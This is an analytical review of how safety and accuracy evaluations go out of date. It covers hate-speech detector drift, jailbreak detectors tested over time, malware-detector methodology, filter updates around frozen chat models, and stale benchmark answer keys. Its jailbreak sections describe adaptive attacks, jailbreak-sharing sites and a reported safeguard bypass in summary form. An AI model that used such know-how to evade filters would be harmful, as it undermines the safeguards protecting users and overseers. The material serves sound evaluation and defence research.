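An older test may not include new words or new targets of hate speech. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, argue that detectors built on fixed lists of slurs become less effective over time, especially when abusers target a community that the list does not cover. Even a short period can matter. McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, looked for words that had gained or lost an offensive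 meaning between 2019 and 2020.

It is harder to show how much these changes in language reduce a detector's accuracy, because the best-known measurements don't separate their effect from that of a changing share of hateful posts.

### A detector that found more hate and scored worse

An early study, *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020), came from Contro l'odio ("Against hate"), an Italian website that monitored tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. The study trained two detectors on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017: a support vector machine, the older type of classifier that the site used, and AlBERTo, a neural network already trained on a large collection of Italian tweets. It then tested the detectors, without retraining them, on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019.

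AlBERTo's F1 score for hateful tweets, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.56 in the first month to 0.33 in the last, and the older classifier's fell from 0.54 to 0.26. Later papers cite these large drops over such a short period as evidence that hate speech detectors go out of date quickly.

AlBERTo's F1 fell because its precision dropped from 60% to 22%, so nearly four in five of its flags were wrong by February. Its recall, the share of hateful tweets it found, rose from 54% to 71%. Over the same months, the share of tweets that the labellers marked as hateful fell from 32.5% to 8.6%.

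A falling share of hateful posts lowers F1 even if the detector treats every kind of post exactly as before. If h is the hateful share, r is recall and f is the false positive rate (the share of harmless posts that the detector flags), then

$$F1_{\text{hateful}}=\frac{2hr}{h(1+r)+(1-h)f}.$$

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. If 500 out of 1,000 posts are hateful, it catches 400 of them, misses 100 and wrongly flags 100 harmless posts, which gives an F1 of 0.80 for both the hateful and the harmless label. If only 300 are hateful, it catches 240, misses 60 and wrongly flags 140 harmless posts. Its F1 then falls to about 0.71 for the hateful label and rises to about 0.85 for the harmless label.

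The same calculation reproduces the Italian results. AlBERTo's September scores imply a false positive rate of about 17%. If that rate and the September recall stay the same but the hateful share of tweets falls to 8.6%, the calculation gives an F1 of 0.32, and Florio and colleagues measured 0.33. For the older classifier, it gives 0.25, and they measured 0.26. The drop in the base rate is therefore enough on its own to produce the whole fall in F1. By February, AlBERTo was also flagging a larger share of both hateful and harmless tweets (about 24% of the harmless ones), but these two changes roughly cancelled out in its F1.

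Florio and colleagues name the lower share of hateful content as a likely cause of the poor scores in the last two months. They also suggest that the share may have fallen partly because the labellers' instructions used examples from earlier years, which could have made newer kinds of hate harder to recognise. If so, some of AlBERTo's apparent false alarms were correct, and the labels were out of date.

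Comparing two versions of a model on tweets from the same month avoids the problem of a changing base rate. AlBERTo scored 0.43 on the February tweets when trained on about 10,000 tweets from September to January, against 0.33 when trained on the older data. Some of the difference may come from new vocabulary. In January, for example, many tweets discussed the Sea-Watch, a rescue ship that the Italian government would not allow into port. But the newer training tweets also included fewer hateful ones, which makes a model less likely to flag tweets, so vocabulary may not explain the whole difference.

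### Newspaper comments before and during COVID-19

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) used a much larger dataset of 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had read every comment before publication and rejected about 6.5%. The researchers treated rejection as the label for abuse and trained classifiers to predict it.

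In one experiment, comments were divided into five four-month periods, and a classifier trained on each period was tested on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on periods after the training period but little or not at all on earlier ones, perhaps because news coverage keeps using old names and topics while it adds new ones.

A second experiment gives a better estimate of how much the age of the training data matters. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on an equal number of comments from the whole 20 months. They tested both on the same comments from the last eight months, so a change in the test's share of abusive comments could not by itself create a gap between their scores. In November 2019, the F1 of the classifier trained on first-year comments was 0.04 lower than the other's (0.66 against 0.69). From March to June 2020, during the first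 months of the pandemic, the gap was between 0.09 and 0.12.

Over the eight months, the older classifier's F1 fell by 0.18, to 0.47. The other classifier's F1 fell by 0.12, even though its training data included comments from the same months. Much of the decline therefore had a cause other than a complete lack of recent examples. But the control was imperfect, because only about a third of its training comments came from the test period. A fully up-to-date classifier might have done better, which would have widened the gap.

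The classifiers in this study represented each comment by its use of 3,000 common words and word pairs. Such a classifier cannot use "lockdown" or "Maskenpflicht" (compulsory masks) as evidence unless those words appear in its training data. A large language model can often infer an unfamiliar word's meaning from context, so these losses are not a good guide to how quickly current chatbots or the filters built from them go out of date. The moderators may also have changed their standards during the pandemic, in which case the labels changed as well as the language.

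### Twenty language models on posts from 2017 to 2022

*Hatevolution* extended the question from older classifiers to language models and the benchmarks people use to compare them. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, several sizes of the open FLAN-T5 and mT0 models, and Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. The first experiment had the models classify Reddit posts with known dates, taken from a collection of online attacks in Singapore.

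For most models, F1 on the hateful label fell between 2017 and 2022, while F1 on the harmless label rose. GPT-4o had the best overall scores, but its F1 on hateful posts still dropped from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute the pattern to models relying on older meanings of words, such as "gammon" as ham, and missing newer insults.

A fall on one label and a rise on the other is also what a shrinking share of hateful posts would produce. The paper does not give the hateful share for each year, but its table of scores contains enough information to estimate it. The smallest FLAN-T5 model never correctly identified a hateful post, which suggests that it labelled practically everything harmless. If p is the share of harmless posts, a model that does this has an F1 on the harmless label of

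$$F1_{\text{harmless}}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

One tool that flagged almost nothing scored 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, so the share of harmless examples must have risen from about 50% to about 71%. OpenAI's moderation tool also flagged almost nothing and had nearly the same scores.

A model's two F1 scores for a year, together with the hateful share, determine its recall and false positive rate. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and for mT0-large, the paper's example of the long-term decline. Only the F1 scores come directly from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from them.

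| Model and year | Hateful share | Recall | False positive rate | F1, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2017 | 50% | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 2022 | 29% | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| mT0-large, 2017 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| mT0-large, 2022 | 29% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o detected the same proportion of the hateful posts in both years, but its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Roughly four-fifths of that fall is due to the smaller share of hateful posts in the later year. That change alone would have reduced F1 to about 0.63 if the model's recall and false positive rate had stayed at their 2017 values.

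The rest comes from a higher false positive rate, which may be due to chance. The 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts, about 60 of them harmless, which is too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 31% from one of 36%. From 2018 onwards, GPT-4o's false positive rate stayed between about 33% and 37%, with no clear trend.

For mT0-large, neither error rate changed noticeably, so the change in the base rate explains practically all of the decline. The model was not much better than a coin toss in either year. A coin toss, which language change cannot affect, would also have scored about 0.50 in 2017 and 0.37 in 2022.

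The dates of the posts are also a problem, because GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023 and every post in the experiment is older than the model. Its scores can show whether posts from some years are harder than others, but not what happens to a frozen model when language changes afterwards. GPT-3.5 is a better case because its training data end in September 2021. The same calculation gives it a recall of 0.93 and a false positive rate of 0.67 on the 2022 posts, compared with 0.91 and 0.66 on those from 2020. These scores show no decline, though one year is a short test. The very high false positive rate is probably partly due to the prompt, which asked whether a post was "respectful" or "toxic", since many posts are rude without being hateful.

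A change in the base rate still matters to the people who use a detector. By the same calculation, about 72% of the 2017 posts that GPT-4o flagged were hateful, compared with about 48% of the flagged posts from 2022. A moderator reviewing its flags would notice the difference. Teaching the model new slang would do little about this, but requiring stronger evidence before flagging a post might help.

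Researchers can remove the base-rate effect from such comparisons by keeping each label's share of the data the same in every year. Alkhalifa and colleagues did this, so the declines they found must have other causes, but none of their tasks involved hate speech.

### New words in otherwise identical sentences

In their second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differed by only one word, which the second sentence replaced with a coinage from 2020 to 2023 that kept the meaning the same. The coinages included new terms ("long covid"), new combinations ("doomscrolling") and new senses of old words ("ice" for vehicles with petrol or diesel engines). A model that interpreted the new word correctly should have given both sentences the same label.

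GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4% of pairs and Perspective in 2.9%. The highest rate was 16%, for one of the FLAN-T5 models, and six of the 20 models had rates above 10%. Larger models did not consistently have lower rates than smaller ones. Several models had a rate of zero because they gave the same label to every sentence.

This design holds the base rate constant, so it is cleaner than the comparison between years. But it has no control in which an ordinary synonym replaces the original word. Language models often change borderline answers after small changes of wording, so some of the 9.4% might have occurred with familiar words too. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, GPT-3.5 should have changed its label more often for words that appeared after its training data ended in September 2021, but it did so for 12.4% of pairs with words from 2020, 21.8% with words from 2021 and 12.4% with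 words from 2022.

Most of the new words also have nothing to do with hate. The experiment therefore measures whether a word like "doomscrolling" disrupts a model's judgement of the rest of the sentence, not whether the model can recognise a new slur. Missing a new slur would be the more serious failure for a safety filter.

### Do older benchmarks rank the models wrongly?

*Hatevolution* claims that static benchmarks don't reliably predict how well models perform on changing language. To test this, the researchers also ran the 20 models on four undated benchmarks and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of +1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that the order is reversed. Seven of the eight reported correlations are negative.

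Even on these figures, the evidence is weak. All eight 90% intervals include zero, so none of the results rules out that the two rankings are unrelated. The upper limits range from +0.08 to +0.53, so most of the intervals also allow a weak positive relationship, and one allows a moderate one. The researchers contrast this with the static benchmarks, whose average correlation with each other they give as 0.36, but the intervals for four of those six correlations also include zero.

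The reported correlations also do not match the scores printed in the same paper. Ranking the models by those scores and recalculating the correlations gives clearly positive values for every comparison. For the sentence pairs, the recalculation uses F1 scores.

| Static benchmark | Reddit posts: reported | Reddit posts: recalculated | Sentence pairs: reported | Sentence pairs: recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
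| HateCheck | −0.27 | +0.70 | −0.07 | +0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | +0.70 | −0.31 | +0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.19 | +0.68 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | +0.66 | +0.19 | +0.57 |

The paper does not explain the difference. The positive values are plausible because the same small models score near the bottom of nearly every test. Many of the 20 models are different sizes of the same few designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 20 unrelated models would. Still, the published scores indicate that a model's rank on an undated benchmark predicted its rank on the dated posts fairly well.

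HateCheck, a set of short constructed sentences, was a poor guide to choosing a detector for the Reddit posts. The top three models on HateCheck came ninth, tenth and eleventh on the Reddit posts. All three were classifiers trained on sentences written to fool earlier versions of them. The highest scorer on HateCheck had an F1 of 0.95 there and 0.59 on the Reddit posts, while GPT-4o had 0.74 on HateCheck and 0.71 on the Reddit posts. Constructed sentences differ from Reddit posts in many ways besides their date, so language change may not be the only cause of the different rankings.

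### Old words with new meanings

A direct test of changing meanings would need sentences that use the same word in its older and newer senses. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (November 2026) built a word list for this purpose in *HALTT*. They began with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive words and looked for words with both a neutral and a derogatory sense. They searched for each word in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024, many from extremist forums.

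To find words whose status had changed, the researchers asked two versions of Google's Gemini 3 to judge the remaining candidates twice, once as a linguist of the early twentieth century and once as a modern one. Two runs of the same model overlapped on only about 20% of the words they selected, so the researchers ran each model ten times, kept the words that both models had selected at least once, and reviewed those by hand. The final list has 19 words, including "snowflake", "karen", "pansy" and "curry", but not "gammon".

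The list could help testers check whether a detector wrongly flags a weather report about snowflakes or misses "snowflake" used as an insult. Franzese and colleagues have not yet tested any detector with it, and they cite the Italian study as evidence that detectors degrade over time. The list contains no reclaimed slurs. The researchers attribute this to their older source, newspapers, which printed few slurs and so left little record of hostile words that later became neutral.

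The long time span limits what the list can show about models in service. Comparing newspapers up to 1964 with posts from 2001 onwards can show that a word gained a hostile use, but not whether the change took months or decades. "Wench" and "swine", which are both on the list, were insults centuries before hate speech detectors existed. For a model that stays in use for two years, only the words that change within those two years matter.

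### Slang that adults and models miss

Young people's slang changes on roughly that timescale or faster. For *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos popular with people born since 2010. They asked 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models to explain each expression and say whether it could be harmful.

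The young people recognised 92% of the possible harms. Moderators recognised 38% and parents 35%, while the models ranged from 32.5% for Meta's Llama 3 to 42.3% for Anthropic's Claude. Many of the difficult expressions can be friendly or hostile. "Let him cook" can mean that a player is doing well and others should leave him to it, or mock someone who is about to fail.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference between the young people and the models. The researchers scored the models against interpretations that young people had validated, which favours the young people. The young people also saw screenshots and imagined conversations, whereas the models' prompts contained only the expression. Without such context, nobody can tell whether a speaker who says "let him cook" is sincere.

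The study took place at one point in time, so it shows a gap in understanding but not that any model got worse, since the models may never have understood these expressions. Parents understood 31% of expressions less than three months old, compared with 68% of all expressions, which suggests that newness matters, at least for adults. The study gives no such breakdown for the models.

The choice of labellers matters as much as the benchmark's date. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) studied language that young people find toxic, to improve detection from their point of view. An up-to-date benchmark labelled by adults could still count some of this language as harmless.

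*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, recommends several controls for systems that interpret messages from young people in crisis, including repeated benchmarking on youth language. Testing the same 100 expressions each year would not be enough, because a model could keep a perfect score while missing expressions that teenagers had started using since. Each round would need new expressions and young people to explain them.

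## How long does a measured resistance to misuse last once attackers learn?

Attackers look for the inputs that a safety test left out, whereas slang and a hospital's mix of patients change for reasons unrelated to a model's weaknesses. When an attempt fails, attackers can alter it and try again. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list this "adaptive query adversary" as a separate type of attacker, who can send many requests and use the replies to improve the next one.

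When ordinary users change their habits, they may shift toward requests that the model handles better or worse, but attackers shift toward whatever works best. The average success rate of the attacks on a tester's list is therefore a poor forecast of what attackers will achieve later. The success rate of the best attack on the list is a better forecast, though a new attack may succeed more often.

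Only one person has to find a new attack, because others can copy it. In 2023, a public website called JailbreakChat let people post jailbreaks and vote for the ones that worked. It listed the most popular first, so visitors needed no skill of their own. Copying a fixed attack rarely works against newer models, but attackers may still need little skill, because software can adapt attacks for them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks that adjust to a model's replies cause most of the remaining failures. Another AI model ran these attacks cheaply and without expert help, and it usually needed to revise an attempt only once or twice.

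### What malware researchers learned about testing

Security researchers had the same problem with malware detectors, which sort harmful software from harmless software. By 2018, published F1 scores for Android malware detectors had reached 0.99, which suggested that little work remained. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that unrealistic tests had inflated these scores. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, trained detectors on the 2014 apps, and tested them on apps from each of the next 24 months.

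Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set, so the detector can recognise the others in the test set by their resemblance. In real use, it also meets families that did not exist when it was trained. Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
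- The harmless and harmful apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by noticing which Android functions they use.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use. For Android, estimates ran from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers settled on about 10%.

They applied the rules to two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. The table gives F1 scores for malware, with the same share of malware in training and testing. The last row gives the calculated score for a useless detector that flags every app.

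| Detector | 10% malware, random split | 10% malware, later apps | 90% malware, random split | 90% malware, later apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Flags everything | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both detectors did much worse on later apps when the test had a realistic share of malware. The decline almost disappeared when 90% of the apps were malware, but only because that test is so easy that even the useless detector scores 0.95. The malware share stayed between 8% and 12% in every month of the realistic test, so a falling base rate can't explain these declines, though it could explain those of the Italian hate speech detectors.

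To compare detectors that decline at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time (AUT). If a test covers N periods and s_k is the score in period k, then

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1+s_2+s_3+\dots+s_{N-1}+\tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}.$$

AUT is the area under the graph of a detector's score over time, scaled so that a perfect score in every period gives 1. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network. Someone choosing by the best published scores would have picked MaMaDroid. DREBIN beat the neural network in the first few months and then fell behind, so the better choice between them depended on how long the owner planned to use the detector without retraining it.

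The area under time (AUT) is a single number, so it doesn't show when a decline happens. A detector whose score falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 has an AUT of 0.70, the same as one that stays at 0.7, but only the first needs replacing by the end. For a safety decision, the month in which the score drops below an acceptable level is at least as useful as the AUT.

Retraining is the obvious remedy, but the extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may perform inconsistently over time.

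### A jailbreak detector trained on one month of attacks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to chatbots in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. They built a dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023, and used it to test detectors that check a user's message before it reaches the chat model.

The researchers had no traffic data from any company, so they had to reconstruct which jailbreaks people were using each day. They recovered 188 archived copies of the JailbreakChat website, with vote counts, and kept 76 distinct jailbreaks. They treated each one as first appearing on the day it received the most net votes (votes for minus votes against). They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw was equally likely to simulate a novice, who picks from the most popular jailbreaks overall, or an experienced attacker, who picks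 from those gaining votes fastest.

This produced about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts. Around 900 more came from JailbreakHub, a collection from forums such as Reddit and Discord, which the researchers relabelled by hand. If a jailbreak lacked a harmful request, they paired it with one from existing lists, using a different request for each jailbreak. The harmless queries came from WildChat, where a manual check of suspicious messages found 54 hidden jailbreaks.

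The detector was a small open language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on the first month of data and then froze. They set it to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless queries, because harmless users far outnumber attackers and even a small error rate would inconvenience many harmless users. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A change in how common jailbreaks were could lower F1, but it could not cause this rise.

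Piet and colleagues then had the detector label each week's new messages and retrained it on those labels as if they were all correct. Nobody labelled anything by hand after the first month. Weekly retraining cut the average false negative rate over the test period from about 4% to 0.3% at the same false positive rate, which was as good as retraining with correct human labels.

The method works if each week's jailbreaks resemble earlier ones closely enough for the current detector to label them correctly. It also needs enough labelled data at the start. With only one week of labelled data and a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector that retrained weekly on its own labels missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% with human labels. When it retrained monthly on its own labels, it missed 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% for a detector that never retrained.

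#### How far do these figures apply?

The rise to 5.5% is an estimate from a partly simulated history. Website votes only roughly track use, since people may vote for a jailbreak they never use, or use one daily without voting. Each jailbreak is also dated by the day it got the most votes, which places some of them later than they actually appeared. The frozen detector's average result varied by about two percentage points either way across ten training runs, and the figure for the last month comes from only one run.

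A bigger problem is that the 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat reuse 76 texts about 40 times each on average, with different harmful requests attached. Some of the jailbreaks in the later months therefore used texts that were already in the detector's training data. The 5.5% false negative rate includes these, so the rate for unfamiliar jailbreaks alone was probably higher.

The attackers in the dataset also had no reason to avoid this detector, because it did not exist in 2023. They were adapting to chatbots that developers kept training to refuse known jailbreaks, and the detector's performance declined as a side effect. Attackers who could test their messages against the detector might have defeated it faster, and if they knew that it learned from its own labels, they could have tried to mislead it.

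Piet and colleagues studied only handwritten, single-message jailbreaks that worked with many different harmful requests. Attacks spread over a long conversation may change at a different speed. To test the effect of a sudden change, the researchers generated attacks with two automated methods absent from the dataset. The continuously retrained detector caught 10% of the effective attacks from one method and 14% of those from the other. A slower system, which judges a suspected jailbreak by whether it makes a test model answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

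In the study, gradual change among familiar kinds of jailbreak raised the detector's false negative rate by about five percentage points in nine months, and weekly retraining removed nearly all of that increase. Against an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak, even the retrained detector missed at least 86% of the effective attacks. An evaluator can use the first result to plan routine updates, but not to set an upper limit on how many attacks of a new kind a detector could miss.

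### Testing one chat model against successive attacks

In this experiment, the frozen model was the detector. The chat model's own refusals may lose effectiveness faster or slower than the detector, and measuring that would require a different design. A tester would save one version of a chat model with its instructions and settings, collect attacks grouped by the month they first appeared, and try each month's attacks on the saved model. If later attacks succeeded more often than earlier ones, the original result would have overstated the model's resistance to those later attacks.

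The closest evidence comes from testing old models with strong attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that models from before 2025, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, failed more than 90% of the time against adaptive attacks. Some recent reasoning models resisted the same attacks almost completely, although advanced attacks over several messages still succeeded more than half the time. The review doesn't compare earlier and later attacks on the same model, so the old models might have failed just as badly at release.

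Evidence from real conversations is more reassuring about attackers. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreaks were not much more complex than ordinary messages and did not become more complex over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic. This counts against an arms race in which users keep inventing more elaborate attacks.

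The study is weaker evidence that an old result will last, because it attributes the improvement to newer models, and a frozen model does not get that improvement. An attack also doesn't have to be complex to be new, since a short, simple message can exploit a weakness that no tester thought to check.

A tester who tried the successive-attack design would have to keep the date in the system prompt fixed, as well as the weights. *The Date You Didn't Set* (November 2026) took jailbreaks that had already succeeded and changed only that date. Up to 32% of the successes it had reproduced turned into failures under other plausible dates. No plausible date made a statistically significant difference to how often models refused harmless requests.

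Selection probably explains the contrast. The jailbreaks were collected because they had worked under one date, and some had barely worked, so a small change was enough to make them fail. The harmless requests had not been chosen by their outcome. If a tester replays last year's successful jailbreaks with today's date in the system prompt, the model could seem more resistant even though nobody has improved it, and attacks that failed last year might succeed under the new date. A fair comparison would keep the date fixed and also repeat the attacks that had failed.

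A model's other instructions can also affect its resistance. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tried three attacks on seven models while varying how the target model was told to behave, such as acting as an expert or using a casual tone. The same attack could become much more or much less successful. An operator who rewrites a chatbot's instructions may therefore change its resistance immediately, even if attackers have learned nothing new.

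### New tactics or more attempts?

Attackers can do more damage by inventing new tactics or by trying more often. A new tactic can raise the share of attempts that succeed above the published test result. Trying more often produces more successes without changing that share.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post describing a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents to search for ways into other people's systems. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the agency found the tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from their failures at once and cost little to run. But the NCSC also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything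 it had seen.

These were break-ins to computer systems, and the finding does not measure how often anyone jailbreaks a chatbot. It does show that attacks can become a more serious problem while the tactics stay the same. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 10 times has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts the chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. A test that reported a 0.1% failure rate would still be accurate, but it would not mean that a determined attacker would almost certainly fail. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. Success is less likely than the figures suggest if the attempts all fail for the same reason, and more likely if the attacker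 learns from each failure.

The *JailbreaksOverTime* figures cover only the first kind of change, in tactics. Piet and colleagues sampled ten jailbreaks from the website for each day, so the number of attacks from that source stayed constant while the tactics varied. Their 5.5% would be the same even if real attackers had become ten times as active and ten times as many jailbreaks had got through.

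The distinction also affects the remedy. If tactics have changed, a developer needs new test prompts and probably a new filter. If only the number of attempts has grown, the old test may still be good enough, and limiting requests per account may help more than another evaluation.

A finding that attacks are not novel can go out of date. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC expected AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changed their goals. On 1 December, a week after the November post, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. That change makes the November description a less reliable guide to next year's attacks, although greater capability does not necessarily mean that attackers are using new tactics.

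### Updating the filters around a frozen model

Developers can answer much of this with a filter in front of the model, which they can change within days, while retraining a large chat model is slow and expensive. Piet and colleagues give this speed as the main reason for using a separate detector, since a deployed model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

An example shows how much protection the filter can gain or lose. Suppose a chat model complies with half of the jailbreaks that reach it, and that its filter misses 0.2% of them. About 1 in 1,000 attempts then produces a harmful reply. If the filter never changes and its false negative rate rises to 5.5%, the figure becomes about 1 in 36. With weekly updates that keep the false negative rate at 0.3%, it is about 1 in 670. A test of the chat model alone would give 50% in all three cases. (The calculation assumes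 that the jailbreaks that pass the filter work as often as the rest.)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went through several such changes in its first two months. At the model's launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber defenders. A result for Fable 5's resistance to misuse therefore doesn't apply to Mythos 5.

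Before the launch, testers from Anthropic, the US and UK governments and outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defined as one that bypasses the safeguards very broadly. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic disabled both products for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

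If that account is right, the pre-launch result was still true, because a narrow bypass is not a universal jailbreak. But the result did not give the government the information it wanted. How long a result stays valid depends partly on the claim being made. Finding a narrow jailbreak disproves the claim that "the safeguards prevent misuse for cyberattacks" but not the claim that "no tester has found a universal jailbreak."

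Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier (a filter that sorts requests) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). The speed of the repair supports the developers' reply. But the 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how often the classifier would fail against the next one. The new classifier could also wrongly flag harmless requests (Montti, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, 2026).

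Developers can loosen filters as well as tighten them. In August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless work, and the drop does not show that more harmful requests got through. A tester would have to send harmful biology requests to the system with its new filter to find out whether they do.

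A filter update can restore protection, but the original result no longer applies, even if the new system is safer, because the test covered the chat model together with the earlier filter. Developers can limit the problem by publishing separate results for the model and the filter, along with the filter's version. If the filter later changed, the model's own result would still be usable, and testers could concentrate on the filter.

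None of this helps with a model whose weights anyone can download, because people who run it themselves can leave out the filters. The NCSC named cheap, capable open models as one of the resources behind the autumn's attacks. If someone finds a new jailbreak for such a model, the developer can release a more resistant version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

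## What happens when news events make a test's expected answers wrong?

Developers use tests of factual accuracy to check whether a model spreads false information. These tests usually come with an answer key, and news events can make its answers wrong. SelfAware, a set of questions from 2023, includes "What is the most populated country in the world?" Its key gives the answer as China, but India now has more people. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

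Either the model or the answer key can be out of date:

| Model's answer | Old key (China) | Updated key (India) |
|---|---|---|
| China | Wrong, but marked right | Wrong, and marked wrong |
| India | Right, but marked wrong | Right, and marked right |

As long as testers use the old key, they will mark a frozen model correct for answering "China", so rerunning the test never reveals the mistake. If the developer then releases a newer model that answers "India", the score on this question falls even though the answer has improved.

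### Five answer keys checked against the web

Jiang and colleagues measured how often such mismatches occur on five benchmarks published between 2017 and 2023. They tested eight fairly small models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Meta's Llama. They looked only at time-sensitive questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. These made up 2% to 20% of each benchmark.

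To find the current answers, the researchers ran automated web searches on 18 and 19 July 2025. The software searched Wikipedia first but found only 22% of the answers there. For the rest, a language model split each question into smaller ones, searched Google up to 15 times, and wrote an answer from the results. A language model also judged whether two differently worded answers stated the same fact.

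Write y for the answer in the key, y* for the answer found on the web, ŷ for the model's answer, and S(...) for the share of time-sensitive questions for which a statement is true. The study's three metrics are then

$$\text{Dataset Drift Score}=S(y\neq y^*)$$

$$\text{Evaluation Misleading Rate}=S(\hat y=y^*\ \text{and}\ \hat y\neq y)$$

$$\text{Temporal Alignment Gap}=S(\hat y=y^*)-S(\hat y=y)$$

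The drift score measures how much of the answer key is out of date. The misleading rate is how often a model loses a mark for an up-to-date answer. The alignment gap is positive if the model's answers match current facts more often than they match the key.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, GPT-4o-mini | Alignment gap, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | +7.6 points |
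| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% | +4.4 points |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% | +13.0 points |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | +15.6 points |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | +14.9 points |

Across the eight models, the misleading rate ranged from 7.6% to 24.1%, and 70% of the alignment gaps were positive. Llama 3.1 came out in the same month as GPT-4o-mini, but on three of the five benchmarks it agreed with the old key more often than with current facts. A model's release date is therefore not a reliable indicator of how current its knowledge is.

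Old answer keys can also give models marks for outdated answers. The share of questions where this happens is the misleading rate minus the alignment gap. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, that share is about 11%, while the model lost marks for current answers on 24% of questions. For Llama 3.1 on BoolQ, the old key wrongly gave marks on 20% of questions and wrongly withheld them on 7.6%, so it made the model look better than it was.

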